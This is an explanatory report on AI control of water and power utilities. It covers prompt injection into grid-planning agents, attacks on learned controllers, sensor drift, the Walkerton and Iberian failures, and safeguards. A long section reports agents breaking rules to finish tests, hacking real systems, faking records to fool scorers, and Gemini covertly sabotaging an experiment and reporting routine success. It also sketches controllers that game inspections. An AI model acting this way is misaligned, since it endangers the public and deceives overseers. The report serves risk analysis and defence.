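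A planning agent like Duke Energy's might one day read files from developers who want to connect a data centre to the grid. If a file contained a hidden instruction to ignore an overloaded line, the agent could leave the overload out of its summary. An engineer who checked the simulation results would find it, but one who read only the summary might approve the connection. The grid would then lose safety margin later, as it would after any flawed planning study. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that injected instructions can persist in an agent, so one bad document could affect how it handles other documents.

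Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude models in a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations, whose output the operator limits to keep voltage within 5% of its normal value. The agents had to decide whether some installations could safely export more power. They often compared the grid's estimated state with independent customer meters without being told to. But a note planted in the information they read led them to approve unsafe requests, and so did a simple error in the records of how equipment was connected. A separate check that the agents could not bypass blocked nearly all of these approvals.

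The check worked because it used independent meters. In a larger test with 1,654 requests, Xia falsified the data reported by the solar installations. A conventional software check that relied on the falsified data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The check with independent meters approved 3.1%, though it also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. When Xia designed attacks to beat the independent check, it approved 20%. The results of this larger test don't depend on whether a language model, conventional software or a person makes the request.

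Xia's attacker knew the operator's model of the grid and controlled the data from every solar installation. Even so, the unsafe requests raised the voltage to at most 6.5% above normal, against a limit of 5%. That might disconnect solar equipment or shorten the life of appliances, but it is far less serious than a regional blackout.

### When learned models are harder to attack

Learned models also have some advantages over simpler controls. Stuxnet hid its work by replaying old, normal readings. Erba and colleagues tested this trick against a learned detector on a simulated water network and found that it raised more alarms than hiding nothing, unless the attacker could replay at least 40 of the 43 sensors. With fewer, the old readings no longer matched the live ones. An alarm that only compares each reading with a fixed limit would not have detected the mismatch. The advantage was less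 clear on the WADI data, where replaying a few well-chosen sensors could still help the attacker.

Engineers can also train a model against attacks, a method called adversarial training. Pan and colleagues took the agent that had won the competition and trained it further while an attacker cut lines. The table shows how many hours, out of a possible 72, the agent then kept the simulated grid running. These runs are separate from the earlier ones, so the figures for the original agent differ slightly.

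| Attack during the test | Original agent | Trained against random cuts | Trained against the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 62 | 72 |
| Random cuts | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Learned attacker | 4 | 2 | 28 |

Training against the learned attacker made the agent last about seven times as long under that attack, and it also improved the agent's performance when nobody attacked. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), grid agents that trained against an opponent scored lower during training, but their results varied less. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes the same approach for demand forecasts, and *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) proposes it for anomaly detectors in water plants.

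The protection depends heavily on which attacks the model has trained against. Training against random cuts did not help against the learned attacker, and a real attacker could study the improved agent and look for new weaknesses. Pan and colleagues kept their attacker fixed while the agent trained, and left the case where both sides keep learning to later work. Even the best agent lost the grid after just over a day of attacks. They compared this agent only with other learned agents, so a utility can't conclude from the experiment whether it would do better than conventional software and a trained operator facing the same attack.

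## Gradual failure without an attacker

Drift, the gradual failure that nobody intends, can begin with an ageing sensor, a worn pump or a change in demand. It affects conventional controllers as well as AI, but learned models add new ways for errors to build up unnoticed.

### An analyser that reads slightly higher each week

Suppose a controller has to keep 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre (mg/L) in the water leaving a plant. Its analyser starts out accurate but reads 0.02 mg/L higher each week as the sensor ages. The controller lowers the dose until the display shows 1.0 again. After w weeks, the real concentration is:

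real chlorine = 1.0 − 0.02 × w

The table assumes that reactions in the water use up 0.6 mg/L before it reaches the analyser.

| Week | Chlorine on the display | Real chlorine | Chlorine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 mg/L | 1.0 mg/L | 1.6 mg/L |
| 5 | 1.0 mg/L | 0.9 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L |
| 10 | 1.0 mg/L | 0.8 mg/L | 1.4 mg/L |
| 25 | 1.0 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 1.1 mg/L |

After 25 weeks, customers get half the intended chlorine because the analyser has aged, yet every archived reading looks correct. An alarm based on the same analyser does not go off. A saboteur could produce the same record by falsifying the readings. Staff who test the water by hand and can measure to within 0.1 mg/L should start to see a difference around week five.

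The chlorine dose has fallen by 31%, so the drop in the plant's chlorine purchases is also a clue. But a utility that had just installed AI to save chemicals might take the lower bill as a sign of success.

An ordinary PLC with the same analyser would make the same mistake, and a learned model might help to expose it. A chlorine model that predicted the dose from the incoming water, as K-water's models do for coagulant, would keep predicting about 1.6 mg/L while the analyser's corrections pulled the actual dose down towards 1.1 mg/L. Staff who tracked the gap between the predicted and actual doses would see it grow.

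### Retraining on the controller's own records

CISA's guidance warns that models may become less accurate on data that differs from their original training data, and advises utilities to keep updating them with new operating data. Retraining helps if the new records are accurate, but in the chlorine example it would remove the warning.

In the 25 weeks of records, the water is ordinary, the dose falls from 1.6 to 1.1 mg/L, and the recorded result is correct every time. A model retrained on those records would learn that about 1.35 mg/L is enough. The gap between its predictions and the analyser's corrections would then shrink.

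Recalibrating the analyser would not remove what the model had learned. If the controller gave the analyser enough weight, the corrected readings would bring the dose back up. If it relied mostly on the model's prediction, the plant would keep adding too little chlorine.

A model can also learn from its own past decisions. Suppose a dosing model first learned by imitating experienced operators, and each monthly retraining lowers its doses by 1%. After a year, it doses 11% too little. If engineers test each new version against the previous month's doses, it will look 99% accurate, because those doses came from the previous version.

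K-water trains its models on one to three years of records. Once AI has run a plant for longer than that, a retrained model may learn only from doses that AI chose. K-water's later measurements of the treated water can break this cycle because they show what the dose achieved, but only if the instruments are accurate.

### Wear that the controller hides

Feedback control can hide wear in a machine by compensating for it. Suppose a town's pump lifts 100 litres a second when new and takes six hours to refill the tank at night. Electricity is cheap for eight hours a night, which leaves two hours to spare. After years of wear, the pump lifts only 80 litres a second, so the controller runs it for seven and a half hours. The tank is still full every morning, but the spare time has fallen to half an hour.

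If the controller still uses a model in which the pump delivers 100 litres a second, it might start the pump with only six hours of cheap electricity left. The tank would then be 432 cubic metres short in the morning, or the pump would have to keep running on expensive electricity.

A controller can also cause the wear. Each start strains a large motor. Suppose a pump motor lasts for 50,000 starts. At four starts a day, it lasts about 34 years. If an AI controller starts the pump 12 times a day to take advantage of changing electricity prices, the motor lasts about 11 years. The utility saves on electricity every month but doesn't pay for the early replacement until about a decade later.

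Engineers can fix this by penalizing each start in the AI's objective. That works for kinds of wear they know about and can price. Safety margin is harder to price because its value shows only when something fails. A grid program scored on fuel costs could save money every day by keeping fewer power stations in reserve, until one of the running stations broke down.

The evidence that conditions drift is stronger than the evidence of how fast AI control gets worse as a result. CISA's guidance lists drift as a risk but does not give a rate. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* found a large shift, 18 standard deviations, in a test plant's chemical readings, but that shift does not measure a working controller's errors. K-water's savings don't show how fast control gets worse either, since a plant can keep saving chemicals while its model becomes less accurate. A utility could measure the decay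 directly by leaving a copy of a model unchanged for a year and comparing its predictions with samples collected by hand at the start and the end.

### Walkerton: twenty years of invented readings

Two disasters that did not depend on AI show how protection can erode before a sudden failure. In May 2000, contaminated tap water killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. The *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traced nearly all the contamination to a shallow well that drew water through fractured rock. Bacteria from cattle manure got into the well after 134 mm of rain fell in five days.

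Ontario required enough chlorine to leave 0.5 mg/L in the water after 15 minutes of contact, but Walkerton's operators routinely used less. For more than 20 years, staff had skipped the chlorine measurement on most days and written invented numbers in the daily log. They knew this broke the rules, but they believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it themselves. Some residents had also complained about the taste of chlorine.

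On 13 May, the foreman visited the well and again did not measure the chlorine. O'Connor found that a measurement would almost certainly have shown that none was left, because the contamination had used it up.

The contamination was probably heavy enough to overwhelm even the chlorine dose that normally left 0.5 mg/L in the water. Following the dosing rule would therefore probably not have been enough unless someone also saw from a measurement that the chlorine had disappeared, and then raised the dose or shut the well. O'Connor concluded that daily testing would very probably have made the outbreak much smaller, and that continuous monitors at the well would have prevented it.

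Walkerton counts as drift because the operators did not intend to harm anyone, although they did falsify records. The general manager then made the outbreak worse by hiding laboratory results from health officials. O'Connor estimated that if the manager had disclosed them, officials would have told people to boil their water two days earlier, preventing at least 300 to 400 illnesses.

### Spain and Portugal: a solution that raised the voltage

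The final collapse of the Iberian grid on 28 April 2025 took about 90 seconds, but the conditions for it had developed over years. According to Digital Substation, a Spanish rule dating from 1998 let the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid run at up to 435 kV. The normal European range is 380 to 420 kV. The higher limit left the voltage little room to rise before generators disconnected.

Most of Spain's renewable plants also ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their own output, not the local voltage. They could have helped control the voltage, but Spain did not require it, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains. As more of these plants connected, the grid depended more on other equipment to keep the voltage down. Some of the conventional power stations responsible for this then did less than the rules required.

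In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung back and forth across Europe at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Spanish operators responded by changing how the grid was connected. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that switching 11 transmission lines helped the swings die away but made the high voltage worse. Because the voltage had dipped during the swings, operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors they later needed.

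ENTSO-E found that the voltage was still within Spain's permitted range after the operators stopped the swings. Each action dealt with the immediate problem and stayed within the limits, but together they used up voltage margin that the grid soon needed.

Digital Substation reports that the grid also passed the operators' standard N-1 security calculations throughout the morning. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that these calculations examine power flows and transmission voltages, whereas this collapse spread through the protection relays of neighbouring plants.

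Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack in Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025. A Spanish government committee ruled one out after examining more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Global News' *Spain’s April blackout was not due to cyberattack, new report shows* (2025) reports that the official Spanish inquiry blamed technical and planning errors. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in ENTSO-E's October 2025 findings had indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final report of March 2026, attributes the collapse to a combination of technical factors and lists no intrusion.

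### What carries over to AI control

The false record is the part of the Walkerton case that applies most directly to AI control, because a drifting analyser can fill a log with normal-looking numbers without anyone lying. If Walkerton's contamination reached the plant in the chlorine example after 25 weeks of drift, the real chlorine level would fall to zero, but the display would show 0.5 mg/L and an alarm set at 0.4 mg/L would not sound. The controller would still raise the dose because 0.5 is below its target, so customers might be better protected than Walkerton's were.

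Walkerton lacked automatic monitoring, but an AI dosing system would have it because it needs continuous readings to work. The inquiry recommended continuous chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) monitors on wells that surface water can easily contaminate (Recommendation 11 in *Part One Recommendations*). A modern AI-controlled plant with accurate monitors would probably have detected what Walkerton's staff missed.

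The Iberian blackout shows how solving one problem can use up the margin for another. A learned controller could repeat the mistake if engineers trained it to stop power swings and left voltage out of its score. It might switch lines very effectively and get excellent results in every test of that task while using up the voltage margin. The N-1 result also applies to learned controllers. A controller's success at keeping the grid within a set of checks is little evidence about dangers that the checks leave out.

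None of these accounts attributes the blackout to a learned controller, and some of the trouble came from too little automation. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, ENTSO-E's experts want automation to replace manual switching. The article also says that a faulty inverter control, part of the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid, set off the first swings, so automatic control can fail too. The blackout is therefore a reason to check automatic controls against several kinds of margin, but it does little to justify keeping them off the grid.

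### One model at many utilities

If many utilities used the same model, they could make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 20 utilities each have a 5% chance that their forecasting model fails badly during a heatwave. On average, one fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail together is about one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model and the same flaw causes every failure, there is a 5% chance that all of them fail at once. The average is still one failure, but neighbours that could help a single failing utility can't help if they are failing too.

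Spain's grid is evidence that a shared design can make failures coincide. Many renewable plants used the same fixed rule for reactive power, so none of them responded to the rising voltage. Solar installations smaller than 1 MW also disconnected in large numbers, and the local network companies could not see their output in real time. However, these were ordinary settings, and the same rising voltage already linked the plants, while two water utilities hundreds of kilometres apart would have no such link.

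The risk is therefore greatest where utilities share both a model and a physical system. Several companies on one grid might use the same pretrained forecasting model and all schedule too little generation for the same evening.

### Skills that operators stop using

If AI controls a plant for 99% of the year, operators get little practice because they run it by hand for only about 88 hours. Divided among four shift teams, that is about 22 hours each, and much of it may come during faults or storms, when the work is hardest. A team could easily go a year without handling a sudden change in water quality on its own.

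CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills and may also miss safety problems that the AI misses. It recommends training them to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, for instance by listening to a machine or feeling it vibrate. CISA treats skill loss as a risk to manage and does not measure how quickly it happens. Crews in Plymouth and South St. Paul kept water flowing by hand in July 2026, which shows the value of manual skills but not how quickly staff would lose them by relying on AI.

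Walkerton is evidence that operators need to understand the health risks as well as the machinery. O'Connor found that the general manager could operate the system mechanically but did not fully understand the health risks of running it badly. The manager had received his operator's licence through a scheme that exempted existing staff from the usual requirements. An operator who has only ever watched AI choose a dose could have the same gap in understanding, although automation did not cause it at Walkerton.

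Skill loss also makes drift harder to detect. An experienced operator might remember that equally cloudy water used to need more coagulant. If nobody at the plant has chosen a dose for five years, that memory is gone, and most of the recorded doses are the AI's own.

### What calibration, sampling and audits catch

Utilities' existing routines stop many kinds of drift. In the chlorine example, calibrating the analyser every four weeks would keep its error below about 0.08 mg/L, and the dangerous conditions in the table would never occur. A single ageing sensor therefore poses little danger to a well-run utility. The routines are weaker against errors they were not designed to find.

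| Routine | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating an analyser | Drift in that instrument | What a model has already learned from the bad readings |
| Testing chlorine by hand | Too little chlorine at that place and time | A short failure between tests |
| Testing for bacteria in a laboratory | Contamination in the sample | Illness before the result arrives, at least a day later |
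| N-1 calculation | Overloads after the loss of one element | Rapid further losses, or equipment missing from the grid model |
| Auditing energy and chemical costs | Waste | Underdosing and wear, which can look like savings |
| Testing a retrained model on recent records | Sudden loss of accuracy | Errors that the previous model put into those records |

These gaps matter more under AI control when people use the routines to justify trusting the whole system. A calibration certificate shows that the analyser was accurate on a particular day, not that the model uses the analyser's readings well or was trained on records from a period when the analyser was accurate.

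Both historical cases also show that a check can find a problem without leading to a fix in time. In 1998, a government inspection found that a significant number of Walkerton's treated water samples contained *E. coli*, and the inspectors stressed the need for enough chlorine. The town's utility commissioners accepted the general manager's promise to fix the problems and never followed up. In Spain, the grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants, but UKERC says the operator was still waiting for regulators to approve new rules when the blackout happened.

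## Could an AI controller sabotage the system on its own?

People carried out all the sabotage described so far, from Boden's radio commands to Stuxnet. An AI system could in principle commit slow sabotage with no outsider directing it. It would need an aim that its operators did not give it and that conflicts with theirs, enough knowledge of the physical process to do harm, the authority to act, and harmful actions available to it that look normal.

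Nobody has publicly reported an AI controller sabotaging a power or water utility on its own. Most of the evidence comes from tests of general agents, which are language models with tools for writing code, browsing websites and sending messages. These agents are a different kind of software from the learned models that run pumps.

| Condition | Narrow controller, such as a dosing model | General language-model agent |
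|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aim | Possible through a badly chosen score | Rule-breaking to finish tasks in real incidents; covert sabotage of a project in simulations |
| Knowledge | How the process responds, nothing about the staff | General engineering, plus whatever site records it can read |
| Authority | Direct control of some equipment | No reported control of utility equipment |
| Passing for normal | Possible by accident | Some faked records and false identities |

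### What a narrow controller could aim at

A learned controller gets its objective from its training. K-water's model, for example, was trained to predict the right coagulant dose from measurements of the water. Those measurements don't show whether staff are watching the model or plan to replace it, so it has no information it could use to plan against them.

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for conflict, because the program keeps whatever behavior scores well. Suppose a plant needs to add 1.6 mg/L of chlorine. Engineers score a controller on how little chlorine it uses, with a heavy penalty if the sample that staff draw at nine each morning contains too little chlorine. If the controller receives the time of day as an input, it could learn to add 1.6 mg/L for two hours around nine and 1.1 mg/L for the rest of the day. It would use 29% less chlorine and never incur the penalty.

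The dose would be right whenever staff checked it and wrong the rest of the time, as if a saboteur had planned it. But this would be gradual failure without intent, because the program would have learned only to link the time of day with the penalty. A sample taken at three in the afternoon would expose the problem, and engineers could fix it by changing the score. The controller could not argue with them or hide a copy of itself, because it can only choose a dose.

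Evidence about language-model agents doesn't carry over directly to narrow controllers. An agent can invent a false identity because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and has tools for contacting people, while a dosing model has neither that training nor those tools. Likewise, a utility that had run a dosing model for ten years without trouble would have learned almost nothing about how an agent would behave in the same job.

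### Agents that broke rules to finish a task

In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The networks were simulated, but AISI gave the agents real internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the attempts took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

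Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the task. Faulty instructions had led some of them to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI could not say for certain when the agents recognised that their targets were real. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review found that Mythos 5 was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it the developers were real.

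A larger incident had begun at OpenAI earlier that month, also during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

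The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Between 30% and 40% of its problems may have been impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead. In a rough analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' work. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

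The numbers make these motives look more certain than they are. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Breaking rules to finish a task is different from wanting to cause harm. An agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face would have had reason to continue the attack after it stopped being useful for the test. But one agent that had assigned parts of the attack to others appeared to lose interest when they found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its task. In another test, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*. Anthropic called this a positive sign but said it needed more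 tests to draw firm conclusions.

Some incidents look more like blunders. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out example tasks on web pages. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world effects of all the cases it disclosed that day to be minor. Anthropic still suspended internet access for its internal tests until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

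One case is harder to explain by the agent's assigned task. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions, but isn't sure.

### Covert sabotage in a simulation

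The closest evidence of an AI working against its operators comes from a test set in a fictional workplace. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in the role of a research agent at an AI company. The agent's team was about to run an experiment on another AI model. Old messages showed that the agent had objected on ethical grounds and that the project leader had overruled it.

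In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the data so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered covertly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in their combined 200 runs.

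Gemini learned from the scenario's messages that it had already objected, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would develop a conflicting aim by itself. But every model had the same messages, and only Gemini repeatedly chose to act in secret. It also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, far more often than the models from other companies. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour and had refined this one using Gemini and one other model, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. Twenty runs without sabotage also offer little reassurance about any one model, because a model that secretly committed sabotage in one run in ten would still have a 12% chance of committing none in 20 runs.

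Open interference was common. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs but told the team. People in an office can reverse such a change the next morning, but an agent that openly blocked a grid switching command during a voltage emergency could cause damage before anyone read its explanation.

### Knowledge of the process

Narrow controllers may contain more information about harmful states than their simple design suggests. A reinforcement-learning program for a grid learns which actions cause blackouts by causing them in a simulator. It learns to avoid those actions because blackouts lower its score, but the same information would be useful to a saboteur.

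Not knowing local details, such as when staff draw samples, is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker who uses a language model. A utility that deployed an agent might give it those details, through maintenance notes, alarm settings and years of operating data, so that it could do its job. Gemini learned the layout of its fictional workplace in a similar way, by reading the team's messages and files.

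Operating records would still have gaps. If a plant has never let its chlorine fall below 0.5 mg/L, its data don't show what happens at 0.2 mg/L. None of the incidents or simulations above required an agent to predict how water or electricity would respond over weeks, so they are not evidence that current agents could plan slow physical harm.

### Authority to act

Of the conditions for sabotage, today's utilities come closest to ruling out authority for general agents. The language-model systems in Busan and at Duke Energy advise staff or run studies, and there are no public reports that they have permission to control equipment.

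An agent's formal permissions are only a partial guide to what it can do, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained access that nobody had given them. An agent could also affect equipment indirectly. If a utility let an agent retrain its dosing model each month, the agent could alter the training data so that the new model dosed too little, even though it had no access to the pumps. In Lynch's simulation, Gemini had almost exactly this kind of access and sabotaged the training of another model. No utility has publicly reported letting an agent retrain its dosing model.

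Staff may be able to take control back from an AI controller. In September, a United Nations scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times. An AI dosing controller would not meet that description as long as staff could switch the pump to manual and knew they needed to.

### Passing for normal

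AI agents have tried to hide what they were doing, with limited success. METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased their logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents.

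The Hugging Face incident weakens that reassurance a little. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent records. All the fakes found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The agents reasoned mostly about deceiving the automatic scorer and rarely about deceiving people.

People were nevertheless slow to notice. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the underlying behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. An agent may not need to hide well if nobody is checking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident, but the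 METR and Redwood investigation did not cover those safeguards, so the claim rests on OpenAI's word.

Slow sabotage would also require an agent to keep the same aim for weeks. Many agents start afresh with each task, so one that made a harmful change on Monday might have no reason to continue on Tuesday. But written notes can carry an aim from one session to the next. Mint reports that an unreleased OpenAI research model added instructions to its own notes to try to escape its usual restrictions. An agent also would not need to keep its aim to make a single lasting change, such as disabling an alarm.

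### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic has published ratings of the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in early 2026 and said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted errors in its training, monitoring and security.

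In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a document on Mythos 5 that rated the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. It settled on "very low". AISI's incident with the same model followed a month later. In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The size of that change is hard to tell because the ratings are words, not probabilities.

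Outside reviewers have broadly agreed, but with less confidence. METR (2026) accepted the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is much less relevant to a utility, because few if any users were letting the model run pumps.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without public notice, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected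 some of its judgements.

None of these assessments covers an AI in charge of a utility. They also rate only the risk of catastrophe, so a "low" rating could be correct even if an agent did serious harm by underdosing one town's water for a month.

### The case against worrying about AI saboteurs

Sceptics can point out that the agents in the two largest incidents were doing what their testers had asked, only too zealously. Their job was to break into computers, and the testers had switched off safeguards. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a genie that grants a wish too literally. Other critics cited by the Associated Press blame the companies' poor security. On this view,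 an agent whose job is to keep water safe would pursue that goal just as zealously, and a utility should worry about passwords and permissions before the agent's motives.

The sceptics are probably right to doubt that an AI controller would sabotage the system out of a desire to cause harm. No published incident shows an agent harming something for that reason, and the best evidence of covert sabotage comes from a scripted disagreement in a simulation. The sceptics' case is even stronger for narrow controllers.

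Their argument is weaker when they assume that an agent zealously pursuing a harmless task will do no harm. The agents at OpenAI put much of their effort into fooling the scorer because they had to achieve the score. At a water plant, the score might be a chlorine reading. An agent told to clear a low-chlorine alarm before an inspection could raise the dose. If it also had permission to calibrate the analyser, it could instead make the analyser read 0.5 mg/L too high. This would stop the alarm and complete the task without the agent wishing to hurt anyone. The readings afterwards would look just like those from an analyser that had drifted by itself.

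## Safeguards against each kind of failure

A utility needs safeguards against sudden intrusion, which mostly control who can reach the equipment, and safeguards against gradual failure, which mostly check what the equipment is doing. A firewall, for example, helps only against an intruder. A hand-held chlorine test can reveal that an analyser is misreading, whether an intruder, an AI agent or ageing caused the error.

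| Safeguard | Sudden intrusion | Slow sabotage | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controllers on the public internet | Closes the easiest route | Stops some outsiders, but not staff or suppliers | No effect |
| Separate office and OT networks | Slows or stops an intruder | Stops some outsiders, but not staff or suppliers | No effect |
| Isolating vital systems in a crisis | Cuts off an outside intruder | Leaves earlier changes in place | No effect, and may hide it |
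| Practised return to manual control | Keeps service going | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices |
| Clean backups | Shorten recovery | Help if a copy predates the sabotage | Help only if the older model still fits |
| Measurements the AI cannot alter | Show what is really happening | Strong | Strong |
| Checks of physical balance | Can expose false readings | Expose false records | Miss some sensor errors |
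| Limits on set-points and their rate of change | Cap the error, at least for a while | Need a limit on total change | Need a limit on total change |
| Comparison with a simple controller | Little use | Strong if it uses other sensors | Strong if it uses other sensors |
| Scheduled recalibration | Little use | Corrects an altered sensor | Corrects an ageing sensor |

### Keeping intruders out and recovering from them

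Taking controllers off the public internet is usually the cheapest of these measures, and it would have blocked the route the July 2026 attackers used. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* reports that the EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and eliminated 350 of those weaknesses. The protection lapses if a contractor later installs a modem for remote support, so utilities have to keep checking for new connections.

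An intruder can still start in the office network, so utilities separate it from operational technology (OT). Data passes between the two through a guarded intermediate zone. The separation fails if a technician carries malware across on a laptop, or if both networks rely on the same password server.

Manual operation kept water flowing in several Minnesota towns in July, but a utility can't know how long switching to manual takes until it has practised. If a tank holds twelve hours of water and staff need three hours to reach every pumping station, they have nine hours to spare. That margin might be smaller in a drill on a holiday weekend. Nobody can operate a grid's fast controls by hand, so grid operators would need to practise returning to conventional software instead.

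A backup made after a break-in may contain the intruder's changes. Suppose a utility makes a backup every month and keeps each one for six months. If an intruder has been inside for nine months, as Dragos suspects happened in Lviv, every copy dates from after the break-in. Some may still be clean, but staff would need the engineers' original program to check them. A plant with a learned controller also needs copies of the trained model and its training data.

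### Finding an error that looks normal

Measurements that the AI cannot alter are the strongest protection against gradual failure because they work whatever the cause. A second chlorine analyser with its own alarm would provide this protection, but might not if it sends its readings through the same server as the first, since a single intruder or software fault could change both sets of readings. Both analysers can also give wrong readings if a technician calibrates them with the same bad solution.

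Balance checks work because matter doesn't disappear. A plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and logs a dose of 1.6 mg/L should use 16 kg of chlorine a day. If the scale under the chlorine tank shows that only 11 kg was used, either the log is false or the dosing pump is faulty.

The same check would miss the ageing analyser described earlier, because the controller actually cut the dose. By week 25, the log and the scale would both show 11 kg.

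Comparing the AI with a simple controller would catch a gradual drop in its chlorine dose. The controller could be a table that gives a dose for each combination of water temperature and cloudiness, running alongside the AI but not connected to the pump. Some difference is expected, because an AI that always matched the table would add nothing, so staff watch for a growing gap. If the table keeps giving 1.6 mg/L and an alarm sounds when the AI's dose is more than 15% lower, the alarm comes just after week 12. By then the real chlorine level has fallen from 1.0 to about 0.76 mg/L. A test that keeps a running total of the differences, such as CUSUM, might trigger the alarm sooner.

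Comparing the AI with a simple controller won't reveal a faulty analyser if both rely on it, because a false reading would make both cut the dose together. The simple controller's table also needs updating when the source water changes.

Recalibrating an analyser that has drifted does not correct the readings it has already recorded. Staff should correct or set aside the records made since the previous calibration before anyone retrains a model on them.

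### Limiting how far a set-point can move

Engineers can also limit how quickly the AI may change a set-point. Suppose the chlorine set-point is 1.2 mg/L and the PLC lets it move by no more than 0.05 mg/L an hour. The largest possible change after t hours is then:

change ≤ 0.05 × t

If a software fault makes the AI send a set-point of 0.2 mg/L, a limit on how fast the set-point can fall keeps it from dropping there at once. It can fall only to 1.0 mg/L in four hours, so staff who test the water by hand every four hours have a chance to step in before much harm is done.

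The same limit does not stop a slow error. If the AI lowers the set-point by 0.01 mg/L a day, the change is less than a hundredth of the permitted rate. After 100 days the set-point has also reached 0.2 mg/L, without ever triggering the limit. Preventing this requires a second limit on the total change, for example 0.2 mg/L in either direction from a value that a person has approved.

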